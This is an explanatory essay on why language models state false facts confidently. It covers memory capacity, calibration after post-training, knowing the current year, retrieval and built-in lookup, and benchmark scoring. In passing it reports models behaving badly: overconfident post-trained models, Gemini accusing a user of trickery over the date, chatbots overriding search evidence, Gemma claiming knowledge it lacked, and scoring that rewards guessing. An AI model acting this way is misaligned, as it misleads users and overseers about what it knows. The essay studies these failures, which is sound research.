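Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a model with limited memory can make confident errors even if it stores each fact separately and nothing interferes with recall. They compare a model's memory for facts to a Bloom filter, a compact record that programmers use to check whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter accepts every item in the set, but it also accepts some items outside it because it does not store the items in full.

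In their setting, the facts follow no pattern, and plausible false statements vastly outnumber them. The memory gives every statement a score between 0 and 1, with a logarithmic penalty for mistakes. Any statement not among the stored facts counts as false, so the memory is never wrong to reject one it has not seen, whereas the argument by Kalai and colleagues depends on questions about facts missing from the training text.

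Guo and Li prove that the least memory needed per fact equals the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the scores of facts and the scores of false statements. The most efficient memory gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false statements a score of zero, but it gives a fraction e of them exactly the same score as the facts. The formula for the memory then becomes:

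bits per fact = log₂(1/e)

A memory that accepts one false statement in 1,024 therefore needs 10 bits per fact. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so this memory would accept an average of 364/1,024, or about 0.36, wrong dates per person. Each extra bit per fact halves that average.

| Bits per fact | False statements accepted | Average wrong birthdays accepted per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 11.4 |
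| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.36 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0003 |

Any cut-off strict enough to reject the accepted false statements would also reject all the facts. A memory designed to reject some facts could accept fewer false statements. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a memory with 10 bits per fact that wrongly rejected a tenth of its facts could accept as few as 0.11 wrong birthdays per person. Avoiding false statements therefore means either using more memory or leaving some stored facts unstated.

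A simple store shows where the errors come from. Choosing one of 365 days takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits. Suppose a store uses only those bits for each person it has learned about, arranged so that the person's name leads to the right birthday, and does not keep the names. Given anyone else's name, it also returns a date, with nothing to show that the date is meaningless. For each of these other people, it accepts one date in 365, which matches the formula.

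Like the memorising model in the previous section, this store only looks dates up, yet it confidently returns a wrong date for almost everyone whose birthday it doesn't hold. To return "not found" instead, it would need extra memory to record whose birthdays it holds. A database keeps that record by storing every name in full.

Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings from all others. Most of the other strings scored close to zero, but some scored as high as the learned ones. When Guo and Li gave more weight to accepting the learned strings, the models also accepted more false ones. The scores required about 12 percent more information than the theoretical minimum for the same error rates. Guo and Li also trained a small set of extra weights for Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers), and the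 results were 14 to 22 percent above the minimum.

These models learned to judge strings, which is simpler than answering questions. The formula is also hard to apply to a commercial model, because nobody outside the company knows how much of its memory it uses to store birthdays.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70 percent should be correct. A well-calibrated model's probabilities may still not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave every answer a probability of 70 percent and was right 70 percent of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers would all have the same probability.

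Models that have only been pretrained are usually well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations on trivia, other factual questions and mathematics, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

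The training methods help to explain the change. Suppose a model is choosing between two birth years, and in cases like this the leading candidate is right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. Pretraining penalizes the model least when it gives the leading year a probability of 60 percent. Post-training might then reward the model for each right answer. If it samples the years in those proportions, it will be right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always gives the leading year, it will be right 60 percent of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the leading year towards 100 percent, although the model has learned nothing new about the date.

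Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue more generally in *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and training on people's preferences both tend to make models overconfident. Training on example answers uses the same penalty as pretraining, so it tends to preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a Mistral model stayed fairly well calibrated after training on examples, but much less so after training on preferences.

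Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, before and after post-training. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | After pretraining only | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 16.7 |
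| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 24.5 |

The gap grew by an average of 15.8 points, although accuracy improved by almost 5 points. Most of the gap's growth came from post-training itself, and the chat format accounted for less than 3 points.

Asking the models for a percentage did not solve the problem. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 39 points before post-training and 61 afterwards. These figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so a model that always said "100 percent" would have had a gap of 75 points. The post-trained models also stated confidence that was an average of 18 points higher when an answer appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

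Chatbots have also failed to lower their stated confidence after doing badly. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which a version of Google's Gemini tried to identify 20 hand-drawn pictures. It predicted about 10 correct answers, averaged less than one, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. The people in the study were overconfident too, but they lowered their estimates after the test.

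Further training can repair some of the damage. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on examples of right answers and of judgements about its own answers, which reduced its average calibration gap from 16.3 to 3.4 points. The test questions came from the same seven sets of tasks as the training examples, so the improvement might be smaller on other questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training reasoning models to state their confidence improved calibration but made it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by that confidence. Training the models on calibration first avoided this trade-off.

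For models that reason before answering, how informative their confidence is also depends on when it is measured. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), some kinds of post-training make confidence more informative during the reasoning, and others do so after the reasoning is complete.

Overconfidence after post-training makes it less useful to ask a question several times, because a model that gives one wrong date a very high probability will repeat it. This does not always happen, as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai even after post-training. It is hard to say how well this applies to the newest commercial models, because Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

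## What happens when the fact is supplied from outside the weights

If a language model states wrong dates because it has no database to consult, giving it one should remove the errors. The current year is a simple first test, because the weights stay fixed after training while the year keeps changing. A model whose training text ends in December 2023 can't have learned from that text that someone is using it in 2026.

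### Two versions of the current year

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used two methods to measure which year models treat as the present. In the first, they gave each model unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the first year for which the past forms are less probable than the others. For example, if a model gives the past forms 60 percent and the others 35 percent after "In 2022 there", but 40 and 55 percent after "In 2023 there", its tense-based year is 2023. In the second, they asked for the current year directly, in ten different wordings.

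Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the tense-based year differed from the end of the training text by an average of about 10 months. An earlier method, based on how well a model predicts a set of test texts, was off by 2.7 years. The tense-based year follows the training text closely. OLMo 2 7B was trained in two stages on different text, and its tense-based year was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. The researchers also counted how often each tense followed the exact words "In [year] there" in samples of the two sets of text, and those counts gave 2020 and 2024.

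The same kind of model did badly when asked directly. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 1B gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between wordings of the question, although its training text ran to the end of 2023. After post-training on example answers, it said 2023 every time. The researchers then repeated the post-training but shifted every year in the examples by a fixed amount, such as 200 years, and the model's answer shifted with them. When they removed all examples containing years, the model consistently said 2021. Post-training therefore made the model's answer consistent and largely determined which year it gave.

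The two tasks also seem to use different parts of the model's computation. In OLMo 2 7B, the choice of tense depended on a single direction in the residual stream at the last token of the year, between layers 4 and 22. Copying the value in that direction from a sentence about another year could change the verb from past to future. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to recalling a fact about a person, with the year in place of the name and the tense in place of the fact. They found no consistent pathway for the direct question. The tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording, and the first token often mattered most even when it had nothing to do with time.

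Developers can supply the year in a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message. The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 1B with every target year from 1900 to 2250. For eight target years between 1988 and 2223, they also tried moving the years in the post-training examples and editing the weights with ROME and MEMIT.

| Method | Year the model states | Tense-based year |
|---|---|---|
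| Target year in the system prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 targets | Correct for 1.7% of 351 targets |
| Post-training on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Correct for one of eight targets |
| ROME edit to the stated year | Correct for all eight targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| MEMIT edit to the tense-based year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight targets |

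The 94.6 percent figure is for a version of the model whose post-training examples included a system prompt with the year. Without that training, the model stated the correct year for only 50.7 percent of targets. Whatever year the system prompt gave, the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030. A model told that it is 2058 could therefore answer "2058" when asked the year, but still write "In 2040 there will be".

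OLMo 2 1B is small, but some larger models behaved similarly. Qwen3.5 9B stated the supplied year correctly every time but used a tense consistent with it for only 1.1 percent of targets. Qwen3.5 27B did best, stating the year correctly every time and using a consistent tense for 53.3 percent of targets. A three-word prompt such as "In 2040 there" also provides little cue to use the date, so the gap between stating the year and using the right tense may be smaller in longer conversations.

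A database program reads the date from the computer's clock and uses it for every query that needs the date. Giving these models the year corrects their answer when they are asked for it directly, but some other predictions that depend on the year stay wrong. The edits that Cohen and colleagues tested had a similar limit, since they changed one fact but often didn't change the other facts that follow from it.

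### Getting the year wrong in public

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, said that 2027 was not next year. The overview quoted in Landymore (2026), *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, said that 2027 was "two years away from the current year (2026)" and that next year was 2028. The free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also first answered no but then corrected themselves, while Gemini 3 answered correctly.

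A missing fact doesn't explain these mistakes, since the summary gave the current year correctly and Claude gave the full date, 15 January 2026, in the same reply as its wrong answer. "No" may have been a likely first word because nearly all the models' training text came from years when 2027 was at least two years away. Each model then had to continue from that word, and ChatGPT and Claude corrected their answers only after writing out the two years. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would resemble the tense results, in which an association from training outweighed a date in the prompt.

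A model can also reject the date it is given. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes an early test in which Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. The model had pretraining data ending in 2024 and no internet connection, and its replies accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it had access to live information. In a database, by contrast, a new entry replaces the old one whether or not the new one is true.

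### Searching for the answer

There are far too many facts to put in a system prompt, so retrieval-augmented generation supplies only the ones that seem relevant. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer as usual. If a passage gives Lovelace's date of birth, attention can copy the date from the prompt, so the model doesn't have to produce it from the weights.

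Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search on news too recent to be in the models' training text. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News articles in six languages and put them to the chatbots, 2,100 questions in all. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6 percent correct, followed by Grok 4 with 95 percent. GPT-5 scored 85 percent and the older GPT-4o-mini 69 percent.

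When the researchers turned search off, accuracy fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent. Random guessing would score 20 percent, so the models could often pick out the most plausible option without having read the news. The multiple-choice format also made the questions easier. On one day's questions, average accuracy was 86.9 percent with answer options and about 70 percent without them.

The researchers then had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause.

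| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant content, or too little | 38.8% |
| The chatbot used a source on the same topic that gave different details | 32.7% |
| The chatbot found the right information but put its answer in the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs | 8.2% |
| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
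| The chatbot misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused time periods or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| The chatbot dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The boundaries between these causes are rough, since all three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5 percent of the errors. Still, over 70 percent of the errors arose in finding a source, and few arose in reading one. Once these chatbots have the right page, they nearly always give the right answer. They ignored the evidence in about 1 percent of all their answers and misread the right source in about 0.4 percent.

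A chatbot can also report a source accurately and still be wrong. One BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language pages gave 10 to 12 percent. A chatbot found the English pages and answered from them. Chatbots did worst in Hindi, at 79 percent, partly because their searches often turned up English pages instead of Hindi ones. A chatbot could likewise get Lovelace's birthday wrong if its search returned the IEEE page with the wrong date.

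Search also gave the chatbots little protection against mistakes in the question. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in each question, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on the originals fell to between 19 and 70 percent. The most easily misled model accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. A database query for an Augusta Ada Byron born in 1820 would return "(0 rows)", but a web search would still find pages about Lovelace, and the chatbot would have to notice that the year was wrong.

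This makes it hard to say how much weight a model should give to claims in its prompt. A model that always accepted the user's claims would have accepted Karpathy's date, but also every false premise. A database program avoids this problem because a query only specifies conditions to match, and new facts enter only through a separate command.

A link to a source does not show that the answer came from it. Oumi, an AI company, reported in April 2026 that Google's AI Overviews were right about nine times in ten, but that about half of all the Overviews contained facts their sources did not support. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the linked pages did not fully support 37 percent of the correct answers when Google used Gemini 2, and 56 percent when it used Gemini 3. Some of those answers may have come from the model's weights,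 in which case the links would not help a reader check them.

Smaller models have more trouble using what a search finds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models a passage that contained the answer, so the search could not be at fault. Of Qwen2.5 3B's failures on this test, 73 percent were answers unrelated to the passage. For example, when asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, the model described it as a body of water. Another 8 percent named the wrong person or thing from the passage. For instance, the model named Liam Neeson, an actor in *Schindler's List*, as the film's director. In 7 percent, the model said it could not find the answer. Another 8 percent were correct answers that the scoring marked wrong because they contained extra words.

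Systems that search over many steps can make the same mistakes at any of them. *SearchAuditor* (2026) classifies the failures of such systems, which include relying on a search result without opening the original page, settling too early on a candidate that fits only part of the question, and attaching a fact to the wrong person, role or time. For example, a system might find the date when Lovelace's translation of a paper was published and give it as the original's publication date.

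### A lookup table inside the model

Search leaves the model unchanged, but Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a lookup into the model in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They argue that an ordinary transformer has no built-in way to look things up, so it has to imitate lookup by calculation, which uses up layers. In one example they reproduce, a model processes the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". The vector at "Wales" represents the country in the first three layers, the title by layer 4, and Diana herself only at layer 6.

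The team, from DeepSeek and Peking University, called its lookup table Engram. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A fixed hash formula turns each group of tokens into a row number. Suppose the tokens for "Ada Lovelace" are numbers 17 and 42, and the table has 101 rows. A simple hash could multiply the first number by 31, add the second and take the remainder after dividing by 101:

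17 × 31 + 42 = 569, which leaves a remainder of 64

The model then reads the vector in row 64. This is a lookup by exact address, so the same two tokens always lead to the same row. But tokens 5 and 10 also lead to row 64, since 5 × 31 + 10 = 165. Engram reduces such collisions by using eight different hashes for each group and joining the vectors from all of them.

The table can't take the rest of the sentence into account, so the model decides how much of the result to use. It converts the retrieved vector into a key k and compares it with h, the current vector in the residual stream. Both are first rescaled to a standard size, and d is the number of entries in each:

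gate = σ(h·k / √d), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If h·k / √d is 3, the gate is 0.95 and the model uses nearly all of the retrieved information. If it is −3, the gate is 0.05 and the model uses almost none. In the trained model, the gate was often high at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

Engram's first step resembles the "hash and lookup" hypothesis that Google DeepMind tested on Pythia and rejected in its strong form. Engram's designers built the hash in, so the model certainly performs a lookup. But the rows contain numbers set by training, not readable facts, so the table is still part of the weights. The table also can't return an empty result, as a database does with "(0 rows)". A made-up name retrieves rows like any other, and only the gate can limit their effect.

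Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same text, one with Engram and one without. Each had 26.7 billion weights. To make room for Engram's table, they removed some of that model's "experts", alternative MLP layers of which the model uses only a few for each token. A third model had the same design as the Engram model but a larger table, for a total of 39.5 billion weights. The figures are percentage scores.

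| Test | Without Engram | With Engram, same total size | With a larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (many little-known subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |

Adding the table improved reasoning most and barely changed scores on PopQA. If factual errors came mainly from the lack of a lookup, we would expect the biggest gains on trivia and little-known subjects. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the table reduces the work done by the early layers, leaving more of the model free for harder problems. The vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the ordinary one.

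Yet the model kept much of its factual knowledge in the table. When the researchers switched the table off, scores on factual tests fell to between 29 and 44 percent of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81 to 93 percent of theirs. Part of the drop may have occurred because the model had never trained without its table. But the result suggests that moving facts into a lookup table changes where a model keeps them more than how many it can recall. We would expect this if recall depends largely on capacity, because the two models had the same number of weights.

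### Models trained to fetch facts

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) moved facts out of the weights altogether by training small models to use an external database from the start. To build the database, they had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then used the results to train a smaller model that marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection. The database has 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Ada Lovelace", "date of birth" and "10 December 1815".

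They also inserted a database request into the training text before each marked fact. The training penalty covered the request and the ordinary words around it, but not the returned value. A wrong prediction of "10 December 1815" therefore added nothing to the penalty, so training did not directly encourage the model to memorise the date. It did encourage the model to learn when to make a request and how to word it.

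When the finished model needs a fact, it writes a request and pauses. A program finds the database entry closest in meaning to the request and inserts its value, and the model continues from there. Unlike an exact search, this can match "birth date" to "date of birth", but it can also return an entry for the wrong subject. The program rejects the best match if its similarity to the request is below 0.6.

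A model of this kind with 382 million weights wrote biographies in which a trusted source supported 31.9 percent of the claims. The figure was 14 percent for a standard model of the same size trained on the same text, and 34 percent for Llama 2 7B, which has about 18 times as many weights. The database also made facts easy to remove. In a test with invented authors, the researchers deleted the entries for some of them. The model's answers about those authors were then statistically similar to those of a model that had never trained on them, and its other abilities did not suffer.

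In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the written request with a vector. Their model produces a marker when it needs a fact, and its internal vector at that marker becomes the query. They paired each fact with a question, such as "When was Ada Lovelace born?", and trained the query to resemble that question's vector and differ from those of other questions. The store returns a short piece of text from the entry whose key is closest to the query, and each entry links to its source document. The table shows percentage scores for models with 360 million weights.

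| Test | Standard model | Model with the store | Same model, store switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard factual questions) | 1.3 | 21.7 | 0.5 |
| Completing factual statements | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| Supported claims in biographies | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The score of 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified is about the same as GPT-4o-mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the test's public leaderboard. These gains are much larger than Engram's, but the comparison does not separate the effects of lookup and extra capacity. The store held about 240 million entries. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, 360 million weights could hold about 720 million bits. That is 3 bits per entry, while a full birthday takes about 16 bits. Many entries probably repeat the same facts, but the standard model still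 had far less room.

Even with the store, the model got more than three-quarters of the SimpleQA Verified questions wrong. Feldman and colleagues found that most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from retrieving nothing, and the model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. Suzgun and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial chatbots, though those are far larger and search the open web. Feldman and colleagues also raised scores by up to 9.3 points by forcing the model to consult the store before it answered, so without forcing, it did not always consult the store when it needed to.

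The store returns the closest entry, so a question about someone it doesn't cover could bring back another person's birthday. Zhao and colleagues' threshold is closer to a database's "not found", but raising it would reject more right matches that the model had worded differently, as well as more wrong ones. Another practical problem is that both of these models build their stores from their own training text. *KARLA* (2026) addresses this by training a model to answer from a database that the user already has, using examples generated from that database.

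None of these results shows that a model will decline to answer when a lookup fails. When Zhao and colleagues disconnected the database, their model still wrote biographies, but the share of supported claims fell from 31.9 to 12.8 percent, slightly below the standard model's. The model had learned during pretraining to fetch facts, but it had not had the kind of post-training that teaches chatbots to say "I don't know".

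## Why "only say true things" is not an engineering specification

To build a system that only says true things, an engineer needs a specification with a condition that someone can check, a point in the system that enforces the condition, and a test that shows whether the system complies. If a model doesn't reliably decline to answer when it lacks a fact, a developer can put "Only say true things" in the system prompt or try to train the model to follow it, but that sentence alone is not a usable specification.

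### A rule that a database can enforce

Suppose the "person" table from the first section also has a column for the date of death. An administrator could add this rule:

```
ALTER TABLE person ADD CONSTRAINT dates_in_order
CHECK (date_of_death >= date_of_birth);
```

The condition compares two dates in the same row, so the program can check it without any other information about the person. It runs this check whenever someone tries to add or change a row. If a clerk mistypes the year of Lovelace's death as 1752, the program returns an error and leaves the row unchanged. To test the rule, the administrator can try to enter a bad row, or count the rows that break the rule. The count should always be zero.

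The rule doesn't ensure that the dates are true. It would accept the IEEE's wrong birthday for Lovelace, 15 December 1815, because she still died later than that. The administrator couldn't write a rule that the date of birth must be true either, because the program has no access to the truth to compare it with. The administrator could require each date to match a trusted reference work, but the program would then be checking only whether the dates agree with that work.

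The rule also allows blanks. In SQL, comparing a date with an empty field gives neither true nor false, and a CHECK constraint rejects a row only if the condition is false. A row with no date of birth therefore passes, and so does an empty table. An administrator who wants every row to contain a date has to add a separate NOT NULL rule.

### The instruction in a prompt

In a prompt, "Only say true things" is more text for the model to process. It can only change the probabilities of the tokens that follow, and nothing checks the output against the instruction and blocks a violation. If the instruction raised the score of "I don't know" by 2 compared with every other answer, for example, it would multiply the odds of "I don't know" by e², or about 7.4. The starting figures below are invented.

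| Question | "I don't know" before | "I don't know" after |
|---|---|---|
| A birth year the model recalls correctly | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| A stranger's birth year, with no date standing out | 10% | 45% |
| A birth year the model confuses with the year of death | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Telling a model to say only true things helps when the question is about someone it doesn't recognize, but hardly affects its confident errors. The instruction need not have the same effect on every question, but it can only work through the signals the model has. Cheang and colleagues found that those signals barely distinguish errors that come from learned associations from right answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays for Kalai even though the prompt told it to answer only if it knew.

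Still, a sentence in the prompt can have a large effect. In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They asked each question once on its own and once with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earned credit. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
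|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

The note made GPT-5-mini answer almost everything. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9. Only about 9 percent of the extra answers were correct, so declining had usually been justified. The note made little difference to o4-mini, which was already guessing.

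Asking for caution had a smaller effect. Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models on the same questions, awarding one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. They used what they call an "open rubric", meaning that the prompt states how answers will be scored. The prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalty for wrong answers.

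They also tried a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If it judges that they don't, the software replaces the answer with "I don't know". The table shows average points per question.

| Model | Question alone | Scoring stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
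| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models how they would be scored helped all of them, but not nearly enough to remove the errors. GPT-5 originally got 49 percent of the questions right. If it had kept those answers and declined everything else, it would have scored 0.49 instead of 0.18.

The consistency check can be enforced, because ordinary software decides which answer the user sees. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 percent of questions to 14 percent, though right answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. But the check only tests whether two answers agree, so a wrong date passes if the model gives it twice.

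### What training can check

Developers can also try to train a model to be truthful, but training needs a score for each answer, and no training program can look up the truth. Kalai and colleagues point out that the text used in pretraining has no labels marking statements as true or false. In post-training, developers score answers using substitutes for the truth.

One substitute is a list of reference answers. Such lists can be very accurate, but the people who write them can make mistakes. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in its test of factual knowledge. If a reference list took Lovelace's birthday from the IEEE page, training would penalise the model for giving the right date. A list also covers only facts that somebody has looked up, and users ask about many others.

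Another substitute is human approval, which rewards answers that people believe or like. A rater who checked a birthday against the IEEE page would approve the wrong date in good faith.

Developers also use other models as graders. Kalai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare answers with SimpleQA's reference list, but they note that model graders sometimes accept wrong answers if they are long, even in mathematics. The grading instructions can also cause problems. In WildBench, a test based on real user conversations, the instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. A grader following these instructions could give an invented birthday more points than "I don't know".

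### When a guess pays

Even with a perfect list of reference answers, a model's score depends on how many points "I don't know" earns. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, so over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 27 points more than one that answers "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, and a wrong answer scores no lower than abstaining.

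A penalty changes this. If p is the probability that an answer is right and L is the number of points lost for a wrong one, the expected score is:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of t/(1 − t) therefore makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. The table shows the expected score for three answers, compared with zero for abstaining.

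| Confidence needed (t) | Penalty (L) | Random birthday (1 in 365) | Birth year held with 60% confidence | Birth year held with 98% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | 0.80 |

Models don't yet follow such thresholds well. Kalai and colleagues told four models to expect scoring equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models generally abstained more often, but all four still averaged below zero, the score for declining every question. Under the formula, that means fewer than 75 percent of the answers they gave were right in the first case, and fewer than 90 percent in the second.

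The choice of penalty can also change which model looks better. On SimpleQA without added instructions, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini on accuracy, 20.6 to 16 percent, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave a little. They argue that developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so methods that reduce hallucination appear to make models worse. The consistency check fits this argument, since it lowered accuracy in all four models when the prompt didn't state the scoring. When the prompt did state it, a version of the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

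This shows that the usual scores favour guessing, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from that incentive. The paper also doesn't document developers rejecting a method for this reason. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask ordinary questions, so a model that handles stated penalties well would still have to judge how cautious to be.

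At least one prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis overall index, now gives credit for abstaining. Factual accuracy counts for 10 percent of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. If a model answers half of the factual questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected score only if the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right. However, most of the index measures other abilities, such as coding and scientific work.

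### Truth, sincerity and silence

The instruction also leaves open what it means to "say true things". *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements, from honesty, which means avoiding statements one doesn't believe. A clerk who has read only the IEEE page and gives Lovelace's birthday as 15 December is honest but wrong. If the same clerk said 10 December to mislead someone, the statement would be dishonest but true.

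Testing a model's honesty requires some way to find out what it believes. Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B tended to answer that it knew items that its internal features marked as unfamiliar. If those features count as something like a belief, such answers were not honest. But a model with limited memory can give a false date exactly the same internal score as a true one. The false answer would then be sincere, so a rule against insincerity would not prevent it.

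Evans and colleagues favour standards of truthfulness partly because outsiders can check a statement without examining the system's beliefs. They propose that systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. They also propose institutions to judge whether systems meet this standard. The standard is much closer to a specification than "only say true things", but someone still has to decide what risk of error is unacceptable.

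The guidelines that AI companies publish for their models differ in a similar way. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasises sincerity. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and convey no more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on the outcome. Kalai and colleagues summarise the December 2025 version as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and as preferring that a model express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong.

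A model that confidently states a wrong birthday it "believes" would satisfy Anthropic's rule about sincerity, though it might break the one about confidence. OpenAI ranks this as the worst outcome, whatever the model believes. Neither company's guidance determines whether a model should give a birth year it holds with 60 percent confidence. Any penalty above zero for wrong answers produces OpenAI's ranking, but at 60 percent confidence, answering is better with a penalty of 1 and abstaining is better with a penalty of 3.

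A single threshold would not suit every question, either. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift, and that overstating the capacity is worse than understating it. A developer could set a different threshold for each use, but would have to estimate the harm from wrong answers in each.

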